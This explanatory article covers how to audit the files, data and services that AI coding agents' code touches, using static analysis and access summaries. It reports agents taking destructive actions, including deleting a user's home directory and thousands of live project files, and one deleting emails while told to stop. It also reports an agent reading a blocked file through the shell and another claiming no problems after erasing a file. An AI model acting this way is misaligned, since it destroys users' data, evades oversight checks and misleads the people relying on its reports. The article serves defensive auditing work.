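# Auditing the files, data and resources that AI-generated code reads and writes

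## Agents that run code, and what counts as an access

An AI coding agent is a language model that does software work by reading files, editing them, running the tests and editing again. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI are products of this kind. The model only produces text. A second program, the *harness*, carries out the actions in that text and returns the results to the model. The word *agent* covers any language model that works this way, whether it issues single tool calls, shell commands or whole programs for the harness to execute.

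Many agents run on the user's own machine, under the user's account. Their code can read, overwrite or delete anything the user can, and the operating system treats a command from a model the same as one a person typed. Anyone who uses such an agent therefore has a practical reason to know which files, databases and network services its code touches. This is harder to find out than it sounds, partly because "touches" can mean several things.

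### How a session runs

A session begins when the user starts the agent in a project directory and describes a task. The harness sends the task to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured message containing a tool's name and arguments. The harness may ask the user for approval before it executes the call. It then returns the result to the model, which issues the next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) call this cycle the agent loop in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They note that one session can go through hundreds of rounds.

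Harnesses offer two kinds of tools for working with files. Built-in tools each do one fixed thing, such as reading a file or searching a folder. For example, if the model calls `read_file` with the argument `src/main.py`, the harness's own code opens the file. Before it does, it has the operation and the path as separate pieces of data, so it can log both, check them against a rule, or refuse the call.

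The shell tool accepts any command. The harness passes the command string to the shell and gets back whatever the command printed. For `cat notes.txt`, the string is enough to tell which file is read. But `python3 setup.py`, an example from Zhong and colleagues, names only an interpreter and a script, and the accesses depend on what is in the script, the libraries it loads and the data it reads. The harness often has the script's text, because the agent has just written the file with a built-in tool, but listing the program's accesses from that text without running it takes static analysis. The resulting finite description is called an access summary.

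Developers could avoid the difficulty by removing the shell, but built-in tools cover too little of what an agent has to do, such as building projects and running test suites. Some researchers now argue for agents with a shell and hardly any other tools. Rules on the built-in tools do not apply to the shell. Zhong and colleagues found cases in which a harness blocked an agent from reading a file through the built-in tool, and the agent then read the same file with `cat`.

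### Resource, access, grant, record

A *resource* is anything code can read or change outside its own memory: a file, a database table, a network host, another process. An *access* is one operation on one resource, for instance a read, a write, a deletion, a transmission or the execution of a program. A short invented script already contains more of them than it has lines:

```
import os, subprocess

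key = os.environ["REPORT_KEY"]
if os.path.exists("old.csv"):
    os.remove("old.csv")
subprocess.run(["make", "report"])
```

The script reads an environment variable, a named value that a process receives from whatever started it. It checks whether a file exists, which is also a read because the answer comes from the disk. It may delete the file. Then it starts `make`, a build tool, and everything `make` does adds to the script's accesses.

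Environment variables don't fit the definition perfectly, because the operating system copies them into the process's memory at the start. They still count as resources because their values come from outside the program and developers often keep passwords in them.

A database table has to count as a resource in its own right. When a program sends the statement `DELETE FROM orders` to a database server, the program's own machine only sends a few bytes to a network host. The server, a separate process possibly running on a distant machine, removes the orders by editing its own files. A log entry that recorded only the bytes and the host would be accurate but useless to the person who owns the orders. Email messages also have to count as resources, because a list of files on the user's computer can leave them out, as it would have in a case from February 2026. TechRadar's *'I broke something'*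 recounts how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her Gmail account after a trial on a small "toy" inbox had gone well. In her real inbox, the agent deleted and archived hundreds of messages in bulk while she told it to stop.

Credentials (passwords, access tokens, and the private keys used to connect to a server) need separate attention. Reading one changes nothing on the disk, but it makes more accesses possible, including on other machines. A leaked credential also can't be made secret again, whereas a deleted file can be restored from a backup.

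A *grant* is the set of accesses that a user or a policy permits, and it is usually much smaller than what the user's account could do. The permission check compares what the code accesses with what the grant contains. Harnesses start from quite different grants. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Cursor's built-in tools may work on files outside the project directory, while Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot deny this and Claude Code asks the user. Some grants do not mention files. In one example from the paper, Codex asks for permission to run a script that changes a word in a single file with `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, and the user answers that Codex need not ask again for `sed -i`. That answer barely limits which files Codex may edit, because the command can edit any file that the account can write.

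An *access record* is a log of the accesses that one run performed. It matters which component writes this log. The agent's closing message is not an adequate substitute because it can be wrong. In one of the reports, an agent stated that no problems had occurred right after it had erased a file.

### Possible accesses and actual ones

The invented script can delete `old.csv`. On a machine without that file it deletes nothing, and the record of that run will contain no deletion. That record is accurate, but an access summary must still list the deletion because it has to cover what the program could do in any run. A record covers only one run, so if an access is missing from it, that is only weak evidence that the next run won't make that access.

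The gap widens when the target of an operation is a value that the program computes as it runs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an example. Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script to clean up the temporary folders that agents leave behind. Claude wrote a test to make sure the script would refuse dangerous targets such as the home directory, and the check identified those targets correctly. But the test's own cleanup step used the same variable name as the check, the variable held the home directory, and the step deleted that directory. The code for that step amounts to "delete whatever folder this variable holds", and the possible folders depend on every earlier line that could have set the variable.

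### Accesses by other processes

An access is *direct* if the program performs it itself, and *delegated* if a process the program started performs it. The distinction matters because one line of the program's text can lead to far more delegated accesses than direct ones. In the script above, the last line makes a single direct access, the execution of `make`, which may result in thousands of delegated ones.

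Zhong and colleagues use `cargo build` to show how much harm a command can do without the user or the agent seeing it. Cargo is Rust's build tool, and it runs small build scripts that come with the libraries a project depends on. If one of those libraries is malicious, its build script can read the user's SSH key and change the user's shell configuration. The approval prompt shows only `cargo build`, and once the command runs, the user and the agent see only what the build prints.

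Delegation can go wrong without any attacker. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a case that rests on a Reddit post, as several in this field do. A user asked Codex for a script in PowerShell, a Windows command language, to remove the cache folders that Python leaves behind. The script passed the work to `cmd.exe`, the older Windows command interpreter, and used a backslash to protect the quotation marks around the path. Some command languages support that convention, but it failed between these two. Running the script deleted the contents of the F: drive, including project files and Docker data. On this account, someone reading the script would have seen a harmless path, and the damage came from how `cmd.exe` interpreted it.

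### API calls and system calls

`os.remove("old.csv")` is a call to an API, the set of functions that a library offers to programmers. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can delete a file, so Python passes the request to it as a *system call*, which on Linux is `unlink` or a close variant. The same access therefore appears as an API call in the source code and as a system call in a kernel-level monitoring tool.

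The commands and function calls in code do not match system calls one to one. Zhong and colleagues list `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove` among the many ways to delete a file. A filter on command strings would have to catch each of these separately, but at the kernel they all use the same handful of system calls. In the other direction, one call to `shutil.rmtree`, Python's function for deleting a whole folder, makes a long series of system calls, at least one for every file, although only the top folder's name appears in the source code.

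Some accesses appear at only one of the two levels. Reading `REPORT_KEY` needs no system call, because the value is already in memory, so a log of system calls will not show that the script read a credential. The kernel can log the script later sending data to a host, but if the connection is encrypted, it will be hard to tell whether the data included the key.

### Path names and the files behind them

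A path, such as `reports/old.csv`, is a string that the operating system uses to find a file on a disk. The system looks up each part of the path in turn, starting at the root of the file system or in the program's current directory.

A shell may change the string before that lookup begins. In December 2025, Willison (2025) posted Claude's diagnosis of why Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The shell replaces `~` with the path of the user's home directory, so the command targeted that whole directory as well as three project folders. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* lists the home directory's contents, including the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The command did not name the Keychain, but deleting it broke authentication in every app, including Claude Code.

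Once the string is fixed, the lookup itself can lead somewhere unexpected:

- The component `..` means the parent directory, but the parent of what? If `build` is an ordinary folder, `build/../data` is the same as `data`. If `build` is a link to `/srv/cache/build`, Linux opens `/srv/cache/data` instead.
- A symbolic link is an entry that contains another path, and the lookup continues from there.
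- A junction is a Windows folder that redirects to a different folder. In the example of Cadzow's *Robocopy — Problems with Junction Points*, `C:\Data01` leads to `C:\Apps\Database\Data01`, and any access to the former lands in the latter.
- A mount attaches an entire file system at some folder. WSL, which runs Linux inside Windows, does this with the user's Windows drives, so that an agent working "in Linux" can read the Windows Documents folder under `/mnt/c`, as SoluTerminal's *Running Claude Code and Codex on Windows* (2026) warns.

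Links and mounts can together affect which file a path leads to. A comment in the Python bug tracker points out that if a Windows machine mounts one file system in two places, a relative link inside it can resolve differently depending on which mount the program came through. The file a path leads to can also change over time. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists an anti-malware product that created a temporary file and soon afterwards deleted it. An attacker who added a junction after the file was created but before it was deleted could make the product delete other files.

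Programs also differ in how they handle junctions. According to another comment in the Python bug tracker, Python's `os.unlink` removes the junction and leaves its contents alone, whereas `shutil.copytree` follows it and copies the contents. `shutil.rmtree` was also said to follow junctions, until Python's developers made it handle them like symbolic links, as Sun (2021) explained in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*. A Go user reported in 2020 that the language's standard function for walking through a folder stops at a junction. Two of these tools may well therefore list different files for the same folder.

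In the forum thread *Cursor doesn't follow symlinks*, a user complained in 2026 that the agent could not find a file in a symbolically linked folder, treated it as missing and created a new one, which overwrote the original. This is one person's report, but the mechanism is simple: the search did not follow the link, while the write did.

### The junction case of September 2026

The best-known example involves Claude Code and again comes from a Reddit post, which has since been deleted, so the details here come from press reports. A developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten went smoothly, but the eleventh required a fresh "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* adds that the existing script, `build_mirror.py`,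 could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old mirror.

The script was meant to delete all 7,332 ordinary files in the old mirror, but the mirror also held 614 junctions (links between folders) that led back into the live project. After 103 seconds, the script's log showed 55,550 deleted files, 48,218 of which were outside the mirror. The script had also emptied the folders where Git, the version-control system, keeps the project's history. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, Git's index still listed 7,221 paths, but nobody could recover the files' contents from it.

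The agent's script had a safeguard for links, but reports differ slightly on why it failed. Centrum.cz reports that the Python script was meant not to follow symbolic links, but a junction is not a symbolic link. TechRadar reports that the safeguard protected the linked folders themselves but not the folders nested below them. Either version fits the developer's own analysis, in which the script left the junctions in place and emptied the folders they pointed to.

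Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss and that the developer was the one who attributed the 48,218 files to the live project, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The mechanism is easier to trust, because programmers ran into it long before agents did. In Apache Bugzilla's *Ant doesn't detect windows junctions as symlinks* (2022), a user of the build tool Ant set up a cleanup task for a folder, `/build`, with the option to follow symbolic links switched off. The folder contained a junction to `/src`, and Ant deleted the user's file in `/src` along with `/build`. R0b0t1 (2021), in *os.walk and other directory traversal does not handle recursive mounts on Windows*, reported a related fault in Python's function for walking through folders, which Python's maintainers closed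 as a duplicate of an older report about junctions. Python later gained a function that tests specifically for junctions, and a code comment in Python's *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction* explains that this is because junctions generally do not look like regular links.

If the harness had paused before the run and shown a reviewer the paths that the script was going to delete, the short form of the list would have had one entry, everything under the mirror folder. The task called for deleting that, so a sensible reviewer would have approved it. The full list would hardly have been better. The script reached every file by walking down from the mirror folder, so presumably all 55,550 paths would have begun with that folder and none would have looked wrong. A path like `mirror\data\prices.csv` looks the same whether `data` is a real folder or a junction into the live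 project.

A reviewer who knew roughly how many files belonged in the mirror might have found the total suspicious, but only if the tool that compiled the list followed the junctions. A tool that did not follow them would have listed only the 7,332 ordinary files, and the total would have matched what the reviewer expected.

A list of *files*, with each path resolved to its real location, would have contained 48,218 lines that began with the live project's folder. A shorter list, of 614 lines, could have given each junction and its target. This information was on the disk, not in the script, and someone could have looked it up beforehand, although a disk can change between the check and the run. A very careful reader of the source might have noticed that the safeguard was too narrow for Windows, but could not have told from it whether this folder contained anything that would make that matter.

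Many Reddit commenters said the developer should have kept a remote copy of the project, and the developer agreed. A backup would have made the deletion an inconvenience, but it would not have helped with the reviewer's problem, and it does not help when the access is the reading of a key.

Anyone who lets an agent run code on an important machine faces three questions. How much can they learn before the run from the program's text and the contents of the disk? Which accesses appear only during the run, when monitoring tools can record them? And what must a summary or record contain to justify letting the code proceed?

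## Computing an access summary without running the code

The ideal static analyser would read a program `p` and print exactly E(p), the set of accesses that `p` can perform. An access is in E(p) if it occurs in at least one run of `p`, for some input and some disk contents. A person can write down E(p) for many short scripts in a minute, but no analyser can compute it for every program, and the methods in use are all designed around this limit.

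### Why the exact set is out of reach

Suppose someone sold an analyser that always printed E(p), and a customer gave it this program:

```
import os
search()
os.remove("old.csv")
```

Let `search()` be any function that works only in its own memory and either finishes or runs forever. The program's last line deletes `old.csv`, and Python reaches that line if and only if `search()` finishes. An analyser that reported whether the deletion belongs to E(p) would therefore also reveal whether `search()` finishes. If `search()` looked for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stopped when it found one, listing the script's accesses would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is still unproven.

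No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish, a question known as the halting problem. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, a *semantic* property (a property of what a program does) that some programs have and others lack. Whether a program can delete a file is one such property. A tool can quickly check whether a program contains the word `remove`, because that depends only on the text.

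If a program can delete a file, a tester who kept trying more inputs for longer and longer would eventually see it happen. But no general procedure can confirm that a deletion will never happen, which is what someone approving a script wants to know.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that is right about every program. It does not stop an analyser from being exact on many programs and erring in a known direction on the rest. For access summaries, the useful direction is to list too much. The analyser computes a set Ê(p), pronounced "E-hat", that contains E(p):

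E(p) ⊆ Ê(p)

This is an *over-approximation*, so if Ê(p) contains no deletion, no run of the program deletes anything. However, Ê(p) may list a deletion or other access that no run performs. Such an access is a false alarm.

An analysis is *sound* if the inclusion holds for every program it accepts, under stated assumptions about the language, the libraries and the machine. It is *precise* to the extent that Ê(p) contains little beyond E(p). An analyser that returns top (⊤), meaning "any access at all", for every program is sound but useless. Cousot's online introduction, *Abstract Interpretation*, describes unsound tools as easy to design, and sound tools that always finish as much harder. Sound tools that always finish and never raise a false alarm are impossible in general, but engineers have built some that come close for particular families of programs and properties.

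### Running a program on descriptions of values

Most sound analysers are based on *abstract interpretation*, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. The analyser works through the program much as an interpreter would, but each variable holds a description of the values it might have, called an *abstract value*. For a string, this might be one exact text, a pattern such as "anything ending in `.txt`", or "any string". For an access, the abstract value pairs an operation with a description of its target, such as "write to any path under `build/`".

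Abstract values have an order. One lies below another if everything it describes also fits the other description, which for paths gives chains like this one:

no path ⊑ `build/a.txt` ⊑ any path starting with `build/` ⊑ any path

The empty description is at the bottom of the order, and the analyser uses it for code that no run can reach. Access summaries are ordered the same way, from "no access" up to ⊤. Moving up the order keeps the analysis sound but makes it less precise, so an analyser that cannot work something out can always move up safely.

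**Branches.** A variable may get different values on the two sides of an `if`:

```
if fast:
    path = "cache/a.txt"
else:
    path = "build/b.txt"
```

The analyser usually cannot tell which side of a branch will run, so after the branch it uses the *join*, the most precise available description that covers both sides. How much information this loses depends on which descriptions the analyser has available. With finite sets of strings, it keeps both paths and loses nothing. If it can only record how a string begins, it must use "any string", because the two paths have no common beginning. For accesses, the join is a union, so if one side deletes a file and the other does nothing, the summary includes the deletion.

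The analysis needs a *transfer function* for each operation in the language, which is a rule that turns descriptions of the operation's inputs into a description of its result. For example, the rule for concatenation turns "any string" plus `.txt` into "any string ending in `.txt`". If a library call reaches outside the program, its rule must also record an access in the summary. The rule for `open(p, "w")` records a write to every path that `p` might hold.

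People usually have to write these rules by hand, because much of a standard library is compiled code that ends in system calls. If a rule omits something a function can do, every summary that relies on it may be unsound, however careful the rest of the analysis is. The analysis has to assign ⊤ to any function without a rule.

**Loops.** Loops cause trouble because a description can keep growing:

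```
path = "a"
while more():
    path = path + "/a"
```

The variable may hold `a`, `a/a`, `a/a/a` and so on, so an analyser that collected these strings one pass at a time would never finish. Instead, after a few passes, the analyser applies *widening*, which replaces the growing description with a larger one that further passes cannot enlarge. Both "any string starting with `a`" and "`a` followed by any number of `/a`" are sound replacements, and the second is exact.

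Finding a good larger description automatically is hard. For strings, this was the main obstacle that Christensen, Møller and Schwartzbach set out to overcome in *Precise Analysis of String Expressions* (2003), which presents a way to determine what values each string expression in a Java program can take. Their earlier analysis tracked finite sets of strings and fell back to "any string" at the slightest complication. The new one gives each expression a regular language (a set of strings that a regular expression can describe) guaranteed to contain every possible value.

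Their method first draws a graph of which string expressions feed into which others. It then turns the graph into a context-free grammar, a set of string-generating rules that can express nesting, such as matched brackets. An algorithm by Mohri and Nederhof, originally for speech recognition, enlarges the set of generated strings until it is regular. In one example, a small recursive method builds strings of the form `a+a+...+a`, and the analysis yields exactly "`a`, then any number of `+a`". A careless enlargement would also admit `a+`, with nothing after the plus sign.

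This analysis handles concatenation most precisely. It handles other operations, such as trimming spaces or replacing characters, less precisely, and when one of them is inside a loop, it may keep only the set of characters that can occur in the string. If the string is a file path and the set includes the dot and the slash, the path could point almost anywhere.

**Functions.** A program may call the same function from many places:

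```
def save(folder, name):
    open(folder + "/" + name, "w").write(text)
```

An analyser can go through a function's body once, record "writes to `folder`/`name`", and fill in the arguments at each call. For `save("build", "log.txt")` and `save("/tmp", "notes.txt")`, it gets two paths. To save computation, an analyser can instead combine the values from all calls into one description per parameter. The two folders and two names then produce four possible paths, including two that the program never writes to. Recursive functions need widening for the same reason as loops.

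### A four-line script, line by line

The following script is typical of what an agent writes to save a report:

```
cfg = json.load(open("config.json"))
out = os.path.join("build", cfg["name"] + ".txt")
open(out, "w").write(report)
subprocess.run(["git", "add", "."])
```

Assume that it runs on Linux or macOS, that the imports load Python's own modules, and that `report` holds a string.

*Line 1* reads `config.json`. The path is a constant, so the summary is exact. The file's contents are unknown during analysis, so the analyser describes `cfg` as "any JSON value".

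*Line 2* performs no access, but it determines the target of the next one. If the entry `cfg["name"]` is missing or is a number, Python raises an error and the script stops. On every run that continues, the entry is a string, and it could be any string, so adding the ending gives any string ending in `.txt`. The pattern `build/*.txt` does not cover every possible value of `out`, although the script's author probably had it in mind because `os.path.join` normally puts a slash between its arguments.

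Line 3 shows why this description is unsound. If the name in the configuration file is `../notes`, the path becomes `build/../notes.txt`, which is outside `build`. If the name is `/home/ana/todo`, the second argument starts with a slash, so `os.path.join` drops `build` and returns `/home/ana/todo.txt`. Even a harmless name like `2026/june` breaks the description if the star does not match slashes, as is usual in shells.

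A correct transfer function for `os.path.join` has to include the case in which the call discards its first argument. The sound summary of line 3 is therefore "write to any path ending in `.txt`". `out` cannot hold every such string (it can never be plain `notes.txt`, for example), but every file whose path ends in `.txt` also has an absolute path, one that starts with a slash, so the script can reach all of them. Because `open` with `"w"` empties an existing file before anything is written, the script could destroy any `.txt` file that the user's account can write to.

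The summary describes path names, so it does not show whether `notes.txt` is a symbolic link to a file with a different extension. Finding such a link, like finding the junctions in the mirror folder, requires checking the disk.

That summary probably sounds much too alarming for a script that saves a report. The analyser could narrow it by reading `config.json`. If the name there is `weekly`, the analyser can compute the exact path, `build/weekly.txt`. That result holds only if nobody changes the file before the script runs, and the agent that wrote the script may well be able to edit the configuration too. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, met the same problem with a tool that receives its path as an argument. Static analysis alone would have had to reject the tool even when the write stayed inside the permitted folder, so they combined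 it with checks at run time.

*Line 4* directly executes `git`. The Python text doesn't show what Git does next, so the sound answer is ⊤. Joining ⊤ with anything gives ⊤, so an analyser that prints one summary for the whole script will report "any access at all" and lose the results for the first three lines. Reporting each line separately preserves those results.

A more precise summary requires a model of Git, in effect a transfer function for `git add .`. In the obvious model, Git reads the files under the current folder and writes to its own data folder, usually `.git`. This is right for most repositories, but a user can configure Git to pass files through an external program, called a filter, whenever it adds them, and that program can do anything. A sound model would have to check the configuration and return ⊤ if it finds a filter or any other setting that starts a program.

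### Adding a check on the name

Now suppose the agent, or a reviewer, replaces line 2 with this:

```
name = cfg["name"]
if not name.isalnum():
    raise ValueError(name)
out = os.path.join("build", name + ".txt")
```

The method `isalnum` returns true only if the string is non-empty and contains only letters and digits. If it returns false, the script stops, so that branch contributes "no value" to the join. If it returns true, the analyser can refine its description of `name` from "any string" to "one or more letters or digits". Such a string contains no slash or dot, so the awkward cases of `os.path.join` cannot arise.

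| Line | Summary without the check | Summary with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read `config.json` | the same |
| 2 | no access | no access |
| 3 | write to any path ending in `.txt` | write to `build/`, then letters or digits, then `.txt` |
| 4, no model of Git | execute `git`, then ⊤ | the same |
| 4, with a model and no configured programs | execute `git`, read the project's files and Git's settings, write to `.git` | the same |

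The check itself accesses nothing, and for an ordinary configuration file it doesn't change what the script does, but it lets an analyser establish more about the script. Anyone who wants agents to write code that is easy to audit could therefore ask them to include such checks, which take a line or two each.

To use the test, however, the analyser needs a rule for `isalnum` and has to track which side of the branch it is on. The graph that Christensen and colleagues build ignores the order in which statements run, so a test in an `if` would not narrow the set of possible strings. They instead gave programmers an operation that declares that a string matches a given regular expression and raises an error at run time if it does not. The analysis can then assume that the string matches, much as an analyser that tracks branches could after the `isalnum` check.

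Python adds further difficulty because a program can change what a name like `open` refers to while it runs. Adam and colleagues built their prototype for tools written in Rust, a language with strict types, and expect soundness to be significantly harder to achieve for Python and JavaScript. An analyser for those languages would have to be more cautious, so it would raise more false alarms.

### SQL statements

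Databases are the easier case, at least once the analyser has the statement. A SQL statement names its tables in its text, so even a query that takes hours to run shows in advance which tables it uses. From

```
DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 7
```

a parser can tell that the statement deletes from the table `orders` and reads its column `customer_id`. For `SELECT *`, which asks for all columns, the analyser also needs the schema, the database's own description of its tables.

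The statement's text does not show which rows it will affect. The parser can report the condition `customer_id = 7`, but the number of matching orders depends on the data. Running a `SELECT COUNT(*)` with the same condition gives the current number, which may change before the deletion runs.

Other accesses come from definitions stored in the database. A name after `FROM` may refer to a view, a saved query that looks like a table, so the analyser has to fetch the view's definition and parse that too. The schema may also link tables so that deleting an order deletes its rows in `order_lines`. Stored functions are the hardest to analyse, because `SELECT tidy_up()` looks like a read, but `tidy_up` can contain loops, branches and deletions. It needs the same kind of analysis as a Python script, with the same theoretical limit.

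All of this assumes that the analyser has the full SQL statement, but programs often assemble SQL from pieces. In an example from Christensen and colleagues, a Java method starts with `SELECT * FROM address` and, if the variable `id` is not zero, appends `WHERE studentid=` and the value of `id`. The programmer forgot the space before `WHERE`, so the query sometimes fails. The compiler does not detect the mistake because it treats the query as an ordinary string. String analysis can find it by computing all the queries the method can build and checking their syntax.

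The same set of queries also shows what the code accesses. In this example `id` is an integer, so no value can add a second table to the query. If `id` were a string from outside the program, it could contain a `SELECT` on another table, and a sound summary would have to include every table that the database account can read. The integer type restricts the query here, as `isalnum` restricted the file name. Programmers can also avoid the problem by leaving a placeholder in the statement and sending the value separately. The text of the statement then stays constant, and the parser can read the tables from it.

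### Checking agent skills against what they declare

Developers have begun to apply such analyses to *agent skills*. A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and often scripts. An agent that loads a skill follows the instructions and runs the scripts with the access it already has. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), most of that access is not declared anywhere a user or marketplace could inspect before installation. The skill format allows a list of pre-approved tools, but in at least one major agent this list only removes the confirmation prompts for those tools, and the skill can still call all the others.

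Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes that each skill declare its capabilities, such as `fs.read` for reading files and `net.egress` for sending data over the network, and that a tool check the skill's scripts against this declaration. For each script, an analyser computes Ê(p), a set of pairs that each contain a capability and a description of its target. The tool then checks whether every pair falls within the declared set. If a skill passes this check and two others on the agent's tool calls, the harness no longer asks the user to approve the skill's declared calls, even irreversible ones.

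The analyser follows the rules of abstract interpretation. In Python, `open(p, 'w')` adds to the summary an irreversible write to any path that `p` may hold, and `requests.get(u)` adds network traffic to any host that `u` may name. Code that can run arbitrary text, such as `eval`, turns the whole summary into ⊤. So does starting another program, unless that program belongs to the skill and the analyser has covered it. The four-line script would fail this check because it calls Git, with or without the test on the name.

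Metere's worked example is a skill that summarises web pages. Its one script fetches a page from a host under `example.com`, stores it in a cache folder and reads it back. The analyser reports that the script accesses `*.example.com` over the network, reads from the cache and writes to it. The skill had declared the network access and the cache reads but not the writes, so its author has to extend the declaration or change the script. Metere calls detecting undeclared access the most common practical benefit of the static check, because scripts change over time and their declarations become outdated.

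The example also shows how much the summary depends on individual rules. `requests.get` follows redirects by default, so a server under `example.com can` send the script to a different host. A rule that records only the host in the original address omits the second host, just as `build/*.txt` omitted `../notes`. It is also unclear why the cache write is classified as reversible, since the rule for `open` in write mode would make it irreversible. Perhaps the script uses another function, or cache folders have their own rule.

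### Are the effect sets finite and computable?

Before introducing Ê(p), Metere makes the stronger claim that, for mainstream scripting languages, the set E(p) itself is "finite, computable, and already produced by existing dataflow analyzers". Taken at face value, this conflicts with Rice's theorem.

His E(p) is not finite in practice, because it contains targets as well as capabilities, and line 3 of the four-line script has a different target for every possible name. Operating systems limit path length, so the number of targets is not literally infinite, but nobody could list them all. Keeping only the capability names would make the set finite, because the vocabulary of names is finite, but the set would still not be computable. The program with `search()` has one of two very small sets, one with a deletion and one without, and no general method can determine which is right.

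On a more charitable reading, E(p) can be larger than the exact set of accesses, since Metere's text requires only that every run stay within E(p). Such a set is computable because ⊤ always qualifies, but the claim then guarantees almost nothing about how closely the set matches what the program does.

His static method works either way, because it computes an over-approximation and never needs the exact set. He also acknowledges the general obstacle when discussing model checking, noting that the unbounded problem is undecidable. The claim matters more for his information-theoretic argument, which gives each script a bound of log₂|E(p)| bits, the logarithm of the number of elements in the set, and therefore gives no bound when the set is infinite.

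A bigger concern is the software that Metere has released. His soundness theorem applies to an analyser that follows sound transfer functions through the program. The default implementation searches the scripts for text patterns using regular expressions. It treats `eval` and similar constructs as ⊤, and Metere describes its verdict as conservative by construction for that reason. But a text pattern has no notion of what a variable holds or what a name refers to. A pattern for `os.remove(` does not match this code, which deletes the same file:

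```
from os import remove as tidy
tidy("old.csv")
```

Another pattern could catch this form. But claiming soundness would require showing that every way of performing an access in Python, shell and JavaScript matches some pattern, which is a much larger task than adding a few patterns. All 53 unit tests pass, but they cover all three of Metere's methods and can only confirm the cases that somebody thought of. He allows for established analysers such as Semgrep and CodeQL to replace the pattern search. Developers use those tools mostly to find bugs, where missing an occasional case is acceptable, so the tools would not by themselves make the result sound.

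*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes SkillFortify, a related tool that produces much coarser summaries. For each kind of resource, such as the network or a database, it infers a level of access from the contents of the skill. A web address in the text implies at least reading from the network, and a request method such as POST implies writing. The tool reports a violation wherever the inferred level exceeds the declared one. The summary is always finite because the list of resources and levels is fixed.

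The paper calls this inference a conservative over-approximation, but these rules match text. A web address in a comment counts as network access even if no script uses it, which is only a false alarm. However, the address rule finds nothing when a script reads the address from a configuration file. Other rules may catch the network call itself, so the tool may still detect the access, but whether the inference is an over-approximation depends on the complete set of rules and on what the paper means by a skill's behaviour.

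Some summaries record more than accesses. The summary in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) also covers what a skill can take in and what it passes back to the agent, because two skills that are harmless on their own may be dangerous when the output of one reaches the other. The tool builds this summary by scanning the scripts and applying heuristics to the natural-language instructions. Heuristics may be the only practical way to analyze prose, but they cannot guarantee that E(p) ⊆ Ê(p), because English instructions have no fixed semantics to prove it against.

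Even a sound summary applies only to the code that the analyser read. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) lists the assumption that code stays the same after analysis among those that carry over badly from ordinary programs to agents, because an agent may revise its own generated code while it works. To catch changes made between signing and loading, Metere's system repeats the analysis when the harness loads a skill and refuses the skill if the result differs from the stored one. If the agent edits a script or writes a new one later in the session, the harness needs a new summary before it runs that code.

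## How over-approximation hides accesses

Suppose one script reads `README.md` in a project folder under the user's home directory. A second script reads the same file and also `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a private key used to log in to other machines. An analyser summarises both as "reads files under the home directory". The summary is sound for both scripts, because neither can read anything outside that directory. But someone deciding whether to run the second script can't learn from the summary that it reads the key.

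A sound summary covers every access a script could make, but it can still be useless, because soundness doesn't limit what else the summary covers. A summary that fits thousands of scripts doesn't help anyone recognise the dangerous ones.

SkillFortify, the tool that infers a level of access for each kind of resource, produces summaries like this by design. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* treats reading any file as READ on the file system and writing any file as WRITE. The summary keeps the highest level for each kind of resource and drops the paths. The paper proves that if the summary stays within the declared levels, so does every operation in the skill's code. This theorem applies equally to the script that reads the key and the one that doesn't. Once a skill writes any file, its file-system entry is WRITE, so its file reads no longer affect the summary.

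### A definition of hidden accesses

Let A be the set of accesses that a program can perform, and let α ("alpha") be the function that maps a set of accesses to the most precise summary available for it. An access a in A is *hidden* if

α(A) = α(A ∖ {a})

where A ∖ {a} is the set A without a. In other words, the program could lose this access and its summary would stay the same. This is a working definition, not a standard term.

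Suppose the analyser can describe a read only by naming a large directory, such as the user's home. The second script's reads of the key and `README.md` are then both hidden, because either one alone would produce the same summary. Removing both would change the summary to "no access", so each read is hidden only because the script also makes the other. A script that reads only the key has no hidden access under this definition, although its summary is just as vague.

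Under the usual conditions of abstract interpretation, adding an access that a program's summary already covers leaves the summary unchanged. So once a script has a good reason to read one file in the home directory, its author can add reads of all the others, and comparing the summaries of the two versions would not reveal them. Metere's system makes such a comparison when it loads a skill, but it also checks a signature over the skill's contents. Only the signature check would expose an added read that the old summary already covered.

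False alarms can also hide new accesses. If a summary lists an access that the program can't perform, a later version could start performing it unnoticed.

The function α is an ideal because it starts from the exact set A, which no analyser can compute for every program. A real analyser starts from the program's text and may return a less precise result than α(A). It can therefore hide an access either because the available descriptions are too coarse to show it or because the analyser could not determine which description applies. To check whether a real analyser hides an access, an auditor can remove the access from the program, run the analysis again and compare the results. If the descriptions are too coarse, improving the rest of the analyser won't reveal the access.

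### Unknown calls, wildcards, hosts and branches

A single unknown call can hide every other access in a script. The call to Git turns the four-line script's summary into ⊤, so the first three lines could read every key on the disk without changing the result. `eval` and similar constructs have the same effect, though Metere expects them to be rare in well-curated skills.

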